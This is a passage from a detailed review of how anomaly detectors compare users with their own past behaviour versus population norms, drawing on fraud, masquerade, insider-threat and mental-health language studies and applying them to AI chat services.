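As more people share an account, its baseline becomes less personal. For five users picked at random, the expected pooled variance is 25 + 144 × 4/5, or about 140. That is a standard deviation of 11.8, compared with 13 for the whole population.

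The opposite mistake happens when sharing begins. If the parent has always used the account alone, the daughter's first week gives a deviation of (40 − 10) / 5 = 6. In computer security, this can be a useful alarm. Lane and Brodley (1997), in *An Application of Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection*, explicitly assume that anything absent from the history represents a different user. Their later paper says anomaly detection covers both hostile outsiders and a colleague who borrows a workstation once. An employer may want to know about both. But an AI company can't tell from a deviation of 6 whether the new user is a daughter or a thief, and a family that shares a tablet may have done nothing the company needs to investigate.

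The standard remedy is to model the account as a mixture of users, each with their own average and share of the use. For two people, the probability density of a score x is

p(x) = q N(x; m₁, s) + (1 − q) N(x; m₂, s)

where q is one person's share of the weeks, m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, and N is the normal density with the given mean and standard deviation s. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that each person produced a particular score, and the service can compare the score with that person's baseline.

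This model treats the score of 25 as unusual because it fits neither user, but it still misses the parent's jump to 30. That score is four standard deviations above the parent's average but only two below the daughter's, so the model gives odds of about 400 to 1 that it came from the daughter in a quiet week. In general, a mixture model based on scores alone does not flag a user whose behaviour is normal for someone else on the account.

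Catching the parent requires separate evidence of who is typing, such as individual profiles within the account, the device, the time of day or the writing style. Profiles are the least intrusive, but people forget to switch them or choose the wrong one. Identifying household members by their writing means monitoring everyone more closely, including people who have done nothing unusual.

The model also has to estimate how many people use the account. If two people use it equally often and their averages differ by less than two standard deviations (here 10 points), their combined distribution has a single peak. In the example, this would be true of 44% of randomly chosen pairs. Each person's history also builds up half as fast, and each new member of the household goes through a cold start.

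One person with two habits can look just like two people sharing an account. Javitz and Valdes give the example of someone who uses a computer either to read mail or to run large spreadsheets. Reading mail takes little processing power and running the spreadsheets takes a lot, so a long spell of medium use would be suspicious even though it matches the user's average. Their system divided the possible levels of use into 32 ranges and recorded how often the user's past activity fell into each. It could then detect activity in a normally empty range without information about why the range was empty.

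They decided not to have the system sort each user's activity into clusters, because it would have had to repeat the analysis every few nights for hundreds or thousands of people. In their experience, such analyses often failed until a trained analyst chose better starting points. Computing is far cheaper now than in 1994, but the scores alone still can't show whether two clusters come from two people or from one accountant who writes novels in the evenings. And if the service creates a new cluster whenever recent scores fit none of the old ones, it may mistake a user who has become dangerous for another family member using the account.

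### Changing habits

Even a long history from one person goes out of date as habits change. The usual remedy for such drift is a moving average that favours recent data:

new baseline = (1 − a) × old baseline + a × this week's score

With a weight a of 0.1, the latest week makes up 10% of the baseline, the week before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. Javitz and Valdes preferred this to a fixed window of past data because the system only has to store a running summary, old behaviour gradually loses influence, and nobody has to choose a cutoff between past and present.

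However, the baseline also follows a user whose behaviour is slowly getting worse. Suppose the user's average rises by r points a week, and the baseline closes a fraction a of the gap between them each week. The gap stops growing at r/a, where the baseline catches up each week by as much as the user's average rises. If r is 0.5 and a is 0.1, that gap is 5 points, or one standard deviation. Ignoring week-to-week scatter, the deviation never exceeds 1, even though the user's average rises by 26 points in a year.

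The scatter does make the climb slightly visible. With the 1% threshold used earlier, the service would flag this user about four times in the year, compared with once every two years for a steady user. But each flag would look like a single, somewhat high week, because the service compares each week only with the recent past. If the user started at 20, they would end the year at 46 and cross the population threshold in about one week out of five. The population norm can therefore catch a long climb that a moving personal baseline mostly adjusts to.

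With a smaller weight, older observations influence the baseline for longer. The next table compares the climbing user with a harmless user whose average jumps by 15 points after a job change. It uses the same 1% threshold and ignores errors in the baseline.

| Weight on each new week | Weeks until a score's influence halves | Deviation after a year of rising half a point a week | Flags in the year after a harmless 15-point jump |
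|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 0 (never updated) | never | 5.2 | 39 |

No row suits both purposes. A weight low enough to detect the climb also keeps flagging the person with the new job for months, while raising it to accept the new job quickly means accepting the climb as well. The 30-day half-life that Javitz and Valdes recommended corresponds to a weekly weight of about 0.15, which is towards the end of the range that adapts quickly. A very short memory also makes the baseline noisy. With a weight of 0.1, the moving average is as precise as a plain average of 19 weeks, but with 0.3 it is only as precise as an average of about six.

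A service could choose the weight by measuring how much harmless users drift. If a user's true average takes a random step each week with variance Q, the moving average predicts the next score best when the weight a satisfies a²/(1 − a) = Q/W. In the example, 0.1 is the best weight if the steps have a standard deviation of about half a point. Over a year, random steps of that size largely cancel out and typically move a user's average by about 4 points, while steps of the same size that all go upwards raise it by 26. The best weight for predicting harmless users is therefore poorly suited to detecting a steady escalation, in which no single step is unusual.

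Someone could exploit this deliberately, and slides by SRI International list it among the weaknesses of statistical profiles. The slides suggest possible solutions, including group profiles, tests for trends and rules that prohibit certain actions outright.

Javitz and Valdes describe a simple trend test from another early security system, Haystack, which compared a user's last five sessions with their last twenty. With weekly scores, the climbing user's average for the last five weeks would be only 3.75 points above their average for the last twenty. Comparisons over longer periods are much more powerful. The user's average for the latest 13 weeks would be 19.5 points above that for the first 13 weeks of the year, or about ten standard deviations for averages of that length. But the person who changed jobs between those two periods would differ by more than seven standard deviations, so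 this test would flag them too.

Longer comparisons also require keeping more of each user's history, and some regular habits take years of data to recognise. With a weight of 0.1, a week's score loses more than 99% of its influence within a year, so a student who takes a toxicology course every autumn would look unusual each time. The 2022 model of computer logins had nearly one month of data, so it could not account for cycles of several months.

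More detailed baselines need even more data. Javitz and Valdes considered recording how often each user performed every possible combination of actions, but concluded that the user would have changed jobs "or possibly died" by the time they had reliable figures.

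## Experiments on recorded computer use and payments

The calculations so far assume that habits scatter around a known average and change at a known rate. Real records of phone calls, computer commands and card payments fit these assumptions less neatly. In some records, researchers know which activity came from a thief or an impostor, so they can count how many culprits a detector catches and how many honest people it wrongly flags. Most experiments on these records follow Denning in giving each user a profile. Very few test a personal baseline and a population norm on the same data, so the most useful results come from tests that add or remove one part of a detector.

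### Cloned phones

In the 1990s, mobile phones broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted. Thieves intercepted the numbers and programmed them into other phones, and the original owners were billed for the thieves' calls as well as their own. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, built a detector for this fraud from four months of calls by customers in the New York area.

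They illustrate why each customer's own habits matter with an example in which half the customers live in New York, half live in Los Angeles, and thieves use each customer's cloned phone in the other city. If an analyst pools all the calls, those from New York are no more likely to be fraudulent than those from Los Angeles, so location looks useless for detecting fraud. Within each account, however, the fraudulent calls are the ones made from the city where the customer doesn't live.

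Their system, DC-1, first compares the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each account and keeps the patterns that recur across accounts, such as calls from the Bronx at night. It then sets a personal baseline for each customer by measuring how much time they spend on such calls during thirty days without fraud. If a customer averages 5 minutes a night, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a 15-minute night gets a deviation score of 5. The system combines eleven such measures and raises an alarm if their weighted total is high enough.

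Fawcett and Provost tested DC-1 on sets of 5,000 account-days (one day of calls on one account), a fifth of them fraudulent. It classified 92% correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 80%. They don't report missed fraud and false alarms separately, so DC-1 could have missed 40% of the fraudulent days and raised no false alarms, or caught all the fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate days. Their cost estimates are more informative. At $5 per false alarm and 40 cents per minute of undetected fraud, doing nothing cost about $18,100 per test set and using DC-1 cost about $5,400.

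To test whether the context of each account mattered, Fawcett and Provost also learned fraud patterns from a pooled sample of 100,000 calls, ignoring which account each call came from. The resulting detectors were 88% accurate and cost about $8,600. But to make the comparison fair, they had given these detectors a personal baseline too. The four-point gap in accuracy therefore shows that it helps to learn how an account changes when someone clones it, but doesn't show how well a population norm would have worked.

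A personal baseline for total airtime, with no fraud patterns, was also 88% accurate and cost about $6,900. Fawcett and Provost thought the cost figure was too favourable, because the false alarms would annoy the company's best customers. They also note that profiles often work well for people who rarely use their phones, since a thief's calls stand out more.

### Impostors at the keyboard

Lane and Brodley tested their command profiles on four graduate students over about four months. For each student, the system stored sequences of 12 consecutive commands and symbols, then averaged how closely the latest 80 sequences resembled the stored ones. With 2,000 sequences per profile and the same threshold for everyone, the system recognised the four owners 99%, 88%, 72% and 70% of the time, and raised false alarms the rest of the time. When another student used the account, the system classified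 them as the owner between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the two students.

In a larger trial, described in *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) recorded 15,000 commands from each of 50 Unix users and treated the first 5,000 as the user's history. They inserted stretches of commands from 20 other people, as impostors, into the rest. They then tested six methods of judging whether the owner had typed each block of 100 commands. The researchers did not know where the impostors' commands were until they had finished.

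Maxion and Townsend (2002) added a seventh method, Naive Bayes, in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*. In the table below, "updating" means adding a user's recent behaviour to their profile as the test goes on.

| Method | What it compares a block with | Impostor blocks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | The user's history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-Match (a version of Lane and Brodley's method) | The user's history | 36.8% | 3.7% |
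| IPAM | The user's history | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Uniqueness | The user's history and other users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Hybrid Markov | The user's history and other users | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | The user's history and other users | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Naive Bayes, no updating | The user's history and other users | 66.2% | 4.6% |
| Naive Bayes, with updating | The user's history and other users | 61.5% | 1.3% |

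The uniqueness method combines the two standards. A command that the user has never typed before raises the score, and raises it more if few other people use it. Among 50 users, a new command that nobody else uses adds 1 point, while one that 40 of them use adds 0.2. Familiar commands lower the score. The method averages these points over the block. It is a graded version of Microsoft's search for sign-ins that are both new to the user and rare among their peers.

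Naive Bayes estimates how likely the user is to type each command:

p = (c + 0.01) / (5,000 + 0.01 × A)

Here c is the number of times the command appears in the user's 5,000 past commands, and A is the number of different commands in the data. A command the user has never typed gets a probability of about 1 in 500,000. The method multiplies the probabilities of all 100 commands in a block, then does the same with a profile of the other 49 users. It raises an alarm if the block fits the user too poorly compared with the other users.

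Methods that used other people's data generally did better. At false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%, uniqueness clearly beat the other five original methods, and Naive Bayes caught over 50% more impostor blocks than uniqueness at a slightly lower false-alarm rate. At false-alarm rates below 0.5%, however, IPAM and Sequence-Match, which use only the user's history, did better than the other original methods. The methods also differ in many ways besides whose data they use.

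A second experiment by Maxion and Townsend comes closer to isolating the effect of the population data. They judged each block on the user's own profile alone, without updating, and caught 62.8% of impostor blocks with 4.6% false alarms. When the other users' profile was included, detection was 66.2% at the same false alarm rate. The population data therefore seem to have added little here. Even this small difference may be due to the impostors, who were different people in the two experiments, although the honest blocks were the same.

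Schonlau and colleagues also tried giving each user their own alarm threshold in the uniqueness method, but found that one threshold for everyone tended to work better. They suggest this is because the scores are already comparable across users. A service can therefore measure behaviour against a personal baseline and still apply a common threshold.

None of the methods is accurate enough to rely on alone. In this trial, Naive Bayes with updating would raise about 142 true alarms and 62 false ones, but true alarms outnumber false ones only because impostors typed nearly 5% of the blocks. If they had typed 1 block in 10,000, about 0.5% of the alarms would be true. Maxion and Townsend considered the results unsuitable for a working system.

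The impostors in these experiments were ordinary people going about their own work. Schonlau and colleagues regard this as the worst case, since a real intruder would probably behave oddly and be easier to notice. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* gives some support to this view. It describes much of the earlier work as author identification, and uses data from people acting as masqueraders on Windows computers. Its method, which models how people search, caught all the masqueraders with 1.4% false positives. Both the data and the method differed from those in the Unix trials, so the better result could come from either.

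### Easy victims and frequent false alarms

Maxion and Townsend also looked at which users their detector got wrong. In the experiment without a profile of other users, they tested each of the 50 profiles against the first 5,000 commands of the other 49 people. This gave every user 49 impostors, whereas 21 users had none in the original trial.

The three users who were easiest to imitate had profiles very close to the group average. The detector missed between 57% and 60% of the impostor blocks on their accounts. It missed none on the account of User 30, who used only five different commands, one of which nobody else used. It missed 3% on another account, where a single command made up more than half of the history.

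A personal baseline thus gives the most protection to people with distinctive habits, at least against impostors. If someone's usual behaviour is close to the population norm, most other people's ordinary behaviour also looks normal for that person. The same probably applies to a shared AI account, where a second person would be much easier to notice if the owner had narrow interests than if the owner used the assistant for many different things.

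Impostors' success varied widely between pairs of users. User 5 passed as User 9 in 46 of 50 blocks, while User 6 did so in only one. Impostors succeeded more often when their data contained many command sequences that at least ten of the users shared, and the amount of shared material explained 52% of the variation in their success. Some of these sequences may have come from scripts that the system ran automatically, and Maxion and Townsend recommend removing such scripts from the data. An AI service might have the same problem with prompt templates that thousands of people copy.

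These experiments give some evidence about what happens when a new person starts using an account, but little about accounts that people already share, because none of the researchers deliberately built a profile from two people's behaviour.

False alarms were also concentrated, with 60% coming from four of the 50 users. Roughly a third of the honest blocks from those four raised false alarms, compared with about 2% for the other 46. Personal baselines can therefore produce repeated false alarms for the same people, just as population norms do.

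The main cause was drift in users' behaviour. User 10, one of the four, began using commands that were nothing like those in their history. Adding a profile of the other users and updating the profiles reduced false alarms overall, but User 10 continued to trigger them. The new commands were common among the other users, so Naive Bayes counted them as evidence that somebody else was typing.

The uniqueness method scores such a change as less suspicious, because a new command counts for less if many people use it. The methods differ because they serve different purposes. A shift towards what other people typically do is a warning when a service is checking whether a stranger has taken over an account, but it is mostly reassuring when the service is checking whether the owner has become dangerous.

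The data don't show what kind of people the four users were. To protect privacy, Schonlau and colleagues analysed only command names and user names. Maxion and Townsend suggest recording people's jobs in future. Fawcett and Provost often did not know even a customer's home town, because many of the phones belonged to large companies. The records therefore can't show whether false alarms were more common among older people, newcomers to a job or people working in a second language.

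### How much history, and how recent

Lane and Brodley tested histories of 50 to 2,000 sequences per student. For the student they recognised best, the recognition rate was 19% with 200 sequences, 92% with 500 and 99% with 2,000. For another student, it was 37% with 500 sequences and 70% with 2,000. A fixed waiting period would therefore be too long for some users and too short for others.

More history also made the profiles more permissive. For the best-recognised student, the chance of accepting one of the other students rose from 9% to 35% as the profile grew from 200 to 2,000 sequences. Another student's profile failed to distinguish its owner from a different student when it held only 500 sequences. The system accepted the owner 21.7% of the time and the different student 22.4% of the time.

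Drift could explain part of this, because Lane and Brodley shortened each history by keeping the oldest commands. The 2,000 sequences covered about a quarter of the best-recognised student's record but less than a tenth of the least-recognised student's. The least-recognised student's profile may have done badly because it was out of date by the time of the test.

Updating helps with this problem, but the results vary by method. With Naive Bayes, it cut false alarms from 4.6% to 1.3%, but detection also fell, from 66.2% to 61.5%. In the trial by Schonlau and colleagues, updating improved the uniqueness and hybrid Markov methods but made the compression and Sequence-Match methods worse.

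The compression method failed because of how it updated the user's profile. It measures how much extra space new commands take up when they are compressed together with the user's history, since familiar patterns need less space. To keep impostors out of the profile, the system did not add high-scoring data to it. The remaining history was therefore unusually typical of the user, which lowered the average score and, with it, the alarm threshold. Eventually, the system began flagging the user's normal variation as an attack. An AI service could have the same problem if it left every flagged week out of a personal baseline.

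Updating also carries the risk that a baseline will adapt to gradually worsening behaviour, like that of the climbing user in the earlier drift calculation. These trials could not measure that risk because all the impostors appeared abruptly, at the start of a block. Lane and Brodley call it "hostile training" when a user shifts the baseline this way deliberately, and they left how to distinguish it from harmless drift to future research.

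### Card accounts and their peers

Bolton and Hand have worked on two methods for card payments: break point analysis, which detects an abrupt change within a single account, and peer group analysis, which detects an account that departs from similar ones. Break point analysis suits many cardholders because their habits are regular. Bolton and Hand note that a customer's cumulative spending tends to rise in a remarkably straight line. A sudden jump or a steeper slope is therefore worth investigating, whatever other customers are doing.

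Weston and colleagues tested the peer group approach on about 4,000 accounts over four months. None of the accounts had fraud in the first three months, and 6% did in the fourth. Every night, the system summarised each account's past seven days by the average payment, the number of payments and how widely the payments were spread across types of business. It then compared these figures with those of the 100 active accounts that had behaved most similarly during the first three months. The comparison used the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the deviation score to several measurements and allows for correlations between them.

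Weston and colleagues then enlarged the peer group to include every other account, which turned the method into a population norm and allowed a direct comparison of the two standards on the same accounts and measurements. They concluded that peer groups could find frauds that did not stand out from the population as a whole. They presented the results as curves without stating detection rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They did not test break point analysis alongside the other two methods, so it is unclear whether comparing an account with its own past would have worked better than comparing it with its peers.

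To deal with fraud inside the peer groups, another version kept only the 75% of members closest to their own peers on that day. This could remove an account that a thief had just started using. It would do much less against a group of steady poisoners on an AI service, because they would all be close to one another.

The choice of accounts also favoured the method. Each account had more than 80 transactions and three months without fraud. Similarly, Fawcett and Provost required thirty clean days, and Schonlau and colleagues required 5,000 clean commands. These conditions exclude new users and anyone who was dishonest from the start.

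New customers would need separate norms. According to Bolton and Hand, people with their first credit card usually begin cautiously, but people transferring a debt from another card often don't. Heavy spending in the first week could therefore be alarming from a first-time cardholder but unremarkable from someone transferring a debt.

### Simulated insiders

Research on insider threats is closer to the problem of AI assistants, because the culprit is often the account's rightful owner. Companies rarely publish records of dishonest employees, so researchers have relied heavily on simulated data. The CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University contain simulated logins, emails, file use, web visits and USB device use for a whole organisation, including a few malicious employees.

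Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi (2022), in *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, used a version with 1,000 employees over 502 days, of whom 70 were malicious. They built a separate model for each employee from the types and order of that person's actions each day. In one run, the system caught 863 of 969 malicious days, or 89%. It also wrongly marked 22,960 normal days as anomalous. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first result as 860 of 966.)

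The false-positive rate was 7%, which Bertrand and colleagues describe as better than that of comparable methods. But only 3.6% of the alarms were correct. An organisation of this size would have to deal with about 46 false alarms a day, and the average employee would receive 23 over the whole period.

Each model allowed for several kinds of normal day, such as one spent mostly on email and another spent mostly on files. Bertrand and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of kinds. With one kind of day per person, the system caught 78% of malicious days and had a false-positive rate of 9.0%. With five, it caught the same share, and the false-positive rate fell to 7.3%. When the model set the number separately for each employee, detection rose to 88% and the false-positive rate fell to 6.9%. This supports the earlier point that a single average is a poor description of a person with several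 routines.

The researchers did not test a population norm in the same system. They also used all the data both to build and to test the models, so each employee's baseline included any malicious days, which could make those days look more normal. The baseline also included behaviour from after the day being tested, which a real service would not have. A program generated the employees' habits, so the false-alarm rate partly reflects how much variety its designers included.

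Newer work replaces these statistical models with language models. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, give a language model ten consecutive events from a user's log and ask it to fill in 17 indicators of insider risk. In the second stage, a language model reads a series of these results and decides which groups of events are malicious. In one version, the first stage also receives the three most similar groups of events from the same user's past, along with measures of how similar they are. The other version omits this history but is otherwise the same.

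Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what a personal baseline adds to a language model's judgement. The history mainly helped weaker models, while stronger ones did about as well without it. The versions with and without the history both beat the best earlier system based on language models. Without the history, the model had only general knowledge of what looks suspicious, which is different from a population norm because it had no information about what was usual in this organisation.

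The history was also rather short. The system searched the previous 500 groups of ten events, but each group starts one event after the last, so together they cover only about 509 events, or about 1.5% of the average user's log. Neighbouring groups share nine events, so during an attack the most similar "past" behaviour could easily be part of the same attack. A longer history without the overlap might have helped the stronger models more.

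The detector that Ghantasala and colleagues tested combines a personal baseline with a comparison to people in the same job, so we can't tell which of the two caused the disappointing result for logins mentioned earlier.

Alghamdi and colleagues drew all their insider-threat examples from the logs of the 99 malicious employees in a simulated workforce of 2,000. The normal examples came from just before and after each person's largest burst of malicious activity, and 46% of all the examples were malicious. They left out the other 1,901 employees, including any with unusual but harmless habits. The test therefore can't show whether a personal history would have protected someone like the toxicologist.

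## Studies that follow one person's language over time

Detecting a stolen phone or password only requires detecting a change in behaviour. A service that uses a personal baseline to spot distress or planned violence also depends on users' language changing with their state of mind in a way the service can interpret. To test whether it does, researchers need the same people's writing over weeks or months and a separate record of how those people were doing.

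### Bloggers and their symptoms

In *The relationship between linguistic expression in blog content and symptoms of depression*, O'Dea, Boonstra and colleagues (2021) asked bloggers to fill in two standard questionnaires every fortnight for 36 weeks. The PHQ-9 rates depression from 0 to 27 and includes a question about suicidal thoughts, and the GAD-7 rates anxiety from 0 to 21. The researchers ran the participants' blog posts through a word-counting program called LIWC, which calculates the percentage of words in categories such as sadness, "I" words or hesitations like "umm". This gave them 68 language measures to compare with each fortnight's symptoms.

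Of the 153 people who signed up, only 38 both completed a questionnaire and blogged in the same period. Among them, 36 already had a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, and 25 were having suicidal thoughts at the start.

O'Dea and colleagues first compared the participants with each other, using each person's averages. Only three of the 204 correlations between a language measure and a symptom remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. People with worse depression or anxiety wrote fewer hesitations, and more anxious people used fewer tentative words such as "maybe". Studies of speech had found more hesitations in depressed people, but these bloggers rarely wrote "umm". A model that combined four language measures for each symptom produced scores that correlated with the real scores at 0.44 for depression and 0.49 for anxiety. The researchers chose the four measures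 using the same 38 people, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new people.

They then used these models to predict each person's symptoms from one fortnight to the next. The correlations between a person's predicted and actual scores were scattered around zero. For anxiety, the average correlation was negative among people with at least ten assessments.

A service that trained a classifier on many people and compared each user's scores with that user's own past would be doing much the same. Subtracting the user's average corrects for their usual level, but it doesn't make the classifier sensitive to their bad weeks. O'Dea and colleagues did not build a separate model for each person, so their group model may have missed telling habits in some participants.

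The study also had little data on each person. Participants completed an average of between seven and eight of the 18 depression questionnaires, and one person who completed nine wrote only six words. With nine fortnights of data, one person's correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The average post was under 200 words, so a word category that makes up 1% of someone's writing would appear about twice in a post, and one extra word would raise the measure by half.

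Symptoms varied less within people than between them, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 5.7 points on the PHQ-9, although *The relationship between linguistic expression and symptoms of depression* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported that 12 of the 38 participants' best and worst scores were at least 10 points apart. The result is therefore weak evidence that changes in a person's symptoms don't show in their language. It is better evidence that a marker found by comparing people may not track changes in one person.

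### Patterns that hold only between people

Psychologists call this problem non-ergodicity. Statistics from a group at one moment also describe one person over time only if the process is ergodic, meaning that it works the same way in everyone and each person's mean and variance stay constant over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes because they have more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. A service that applied the group pattern to one person would wrongly expect fewer errors when that person typed faster.

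To see how large the problem is, they reanalysed six datasets in which people had repeatedly reported their feelings or worn heart monitors. They calculated correlations between people from one observation per participant, and correlations within a person from all of that person's observations. The table shows some of the results.

| Pair of measurements | Average correlation between people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of the within-person correlations |
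|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative feelings (patients with depression) | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |

The two averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons. In all nine, correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as from one snapshot of the group to another. Little of this is due to chance. The first three rows come from 78 people who each answered about 130 surveys, enough that chance alone would give the correlations between mood and worry a standard deviation of about 0.07. The review *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that a few of these people had a negative correlation between fear and avoidance, meaning they tended to avoid things less when they were more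 afraid.

The same is true of biological measurements. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that people with mood disorders have higher average levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but that a study of 30 individuals found the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Measurement error could explain part of the gap. Suppose each PHQ-9 score in the blog study contained a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. That error would account for about half of the variance in one person's scores over time, but under 2% of the variance between people's averages. A true correlation of 0.44 would then appear as 0.31 within a person and hardly change between people. But 0.31 is still well above the near-zero values that O'Dea and colleagues found.

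Because of non-ergodicity, the same deviation score can mean different things for different users. To learn whether a user's unusual weeks are bad ones, a chat service would need to know how that user felt in many earlier weeks, and it rarely has that information.

### Facebook posts before hospital visits

Some studies have found informative changes in a person's language over time. Guntuku, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, studied patients of an urban health system who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They analysed 419 emergency visits that did not lead to admission and 167 hospital admissions, with one visit of each kind per patient.

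For each patient, the researchers measured how language changed between two 30-day periods before the visit, separated by a 15-day gap. They measured the change before a random date in the same way and subtracted it from the change before the visit. Each patient thus served as their own control, and the subtraction helped to remove slow trends such as a growing use of hashtags.

A program trained on some patients could partly recognise the changes in others. Given one period before an emergency visit and one before a random date, it would correctly tell which was which about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For hospital admissions, the figure was 70%. Fawcett and Provost's detector for cloned phones similarly learned from many accounts how a single account changes.

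Models developed on other people scored posts as more depressed and anxious before emergency visits. The effect was small. If the changes are normally distributed, depressed language would rise more before a visit than before a random date in about 57% of comparisons. This is still evidence against the strongest interpretation of the blog study, because a measure developed on a group changed in the expected direction within individuals.

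"I" words are harder to interpret. O'Dea and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found depressed people use more of them, but Guntuku and colleagues report that patients used fewer before a hospital visit. The tables from Guntuku and colleagues give the same figures for "I" words as for informal speech, so one set may be a copying error. The marker is also unreliable in other groups. *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling* (2025) reports no relation between counselling clients' depression scores and their use of "I" words.

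Most of the patients went to hospital for reasons other than a mental health crisis. Emergency visits were mainly for abdominal pain, chest pain and headache, and many admissions were related to pregnancy. Before admissions, the topic that increased most included words such as "doctors", "waiting" and "appointment", and one patient wrote about surgery planned for the next day. The program may therefore have partly detected people talking about a visit they already expected. The patients were mostly young African American women, and Guntuku and colleagues warn that language patterns may differ elsewhere.

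### Moments of change

*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) looks for changes over days instead of months, using posts from TalkLife, an online peer-support network for mental health. It defines a switch as a sudden change of mood from positive to negative or the reverse, and an escalation as a gradual move towards a more extreme mood in either direction.

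The researchers looked for dates when a user's posting frequency had changed and collected all of that user's posts from the week before and the week after into a timeline. They selected 500 timelines, each from a different user, with 18,702 posts in total. Three annotators read each timeline as a whole and marked the posts that belonged to a switch or an escalation. A label counted if at least two annotators agreed, which produced 885 switch posts and 2,018 escalation posts.

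The annotators often disagreed. Of the posts that anyone marked as part of a switch, at least two annotators agreed on 30% and all three on only 8%. For escalations, the figures were 50% and 19%. The only native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either of the other two annotators, often because of very subtle cues.

The next table compares random guessing with two versions of a language model, one that classified each post separately and one that classified it in the context of the user's timeline.

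| Method | Share of switches found | Share of switch alarms that were correct | Share of escalations found | Share of escalation alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Each post separately | 32% | 26% | 48% | 40% |
| Each post within the timeline | 26% | 40% | 46% | 57% |

The timeline made alarms much more accurate, although the model found slightly fewer of the changes. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct and the share of changes found, on a scale from 0 to 1. The timeline version scored 0.32 for switches and 0.51 for escalations, compared with 0.29 and 0.44 for separate posts. This is evidence that a user's other posts help to interpret the current one. But the model read each timeline in both directions, so, like the baselines of Bertrand and colleagues, it used later behaviour that a real service would not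 have, and the annotators could also look ahead.

The escalations here took place within about two weeks, and the model compared whole posts instead of updating an average. The better result for escalations therefore need not conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a moving baseline barely detected a year-long rise in a user's score.

Some of the mistakes came from using a population norm as a personal baseline. Most posts on TalkLife are gloomy, so the model learned to classify a gloomy tone as normal and a cheerful one as a change. One user regularly posted friendly wishes to everyone, then wrote two unhappy posts about school and a painful leg. The annotators marked the unhappy posts as a switch, but the model missed both and labelled the friendly ones as switches.

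The model also missed some posts in which users said outright that they were about to hurt themselves. Tsakalidis and colleagues suggest adding a detector that checks each post for signs of self-harm, much like the fixed rules that Javitz and Valdes ran alongside their profiles.

### Personal, general and blended models

Two recent studies compare personal and general models on the same people. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,680 short phone surveys from 97 adolescents. (This is a different Fisher from the 2018 study.) In each survey, participants rated how sad, nervous and angry they felt, and described what they had been thinking about and their best and worst recent moments. The researchers then tried to predict the average of the three ratings from the written answers.

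One model trained on everyone reached an R² of 0.38 across all the surveys. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and runs from 0 to 1. When calculated separately for each person, the same model's R² averaged only 0.10. Much of its apparent success had come from distinguishing unhappy teenagers from happier ones, which is little help in noticing when one of them gets worse.

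Separate models for each participant also had an average R² of 0.10. Their typical error was slightly smaller than the general model's, at 0.47 points compared with 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the general model's predictions correlated significantly with the actual ratings for 53 of the 97 participants, compared with only 42 for the personal models. The personal models could learn that one teenager felt worse when writing about family and another when writing about work, but each had far less data to learn from.

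GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, did about as well without any training on these surveys. Its ratings of the emotions in the answers also had an average R² of 0.10, with significant correlations for 55 participants. Its typical error was larger, at 0.85 points, perhaps partly because it rated emotions from 1 to 5 while the participants used a scale from 0 to 4.

Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues also picked the best model for each person, and report significant correlations for 91–95% of participants, depending on the emotion. They seem to have chosen the models using the same results they reported, which would make these percentages too high. A service would have to choose a model for a new user before knowing how well it worked for that person. The researchers also cite a study of stress in which general models did better at first but personal models overtook them as data accumulated,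 much as shrinkage theory would predict.

*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) added a blended model to the comparison. The study followed 24 students for up to a year, using phone data on movement, location and screen use instead of language. The students rated their feelings daily from 0 to 100. The general model used only the phone data, the blended model also used a label for which student each day came from, and each personal model was trained on one student's data. A negative R² in this study means that a model did worse than always guessing the average.

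| Rating | General: R² (typical error) | Blended: R² (typical error) | Personal: R² (typical error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.14 (17.0) | 0.18 (16.6) | −0.08 (15.0) |
| Happiness | 0.38 (22.7) | 0.50 (20.3) | −0.09 (18.8) |
| Stress | 0.21 (22.4) | 0.33 (20.7) | −0.09 (20.1) |

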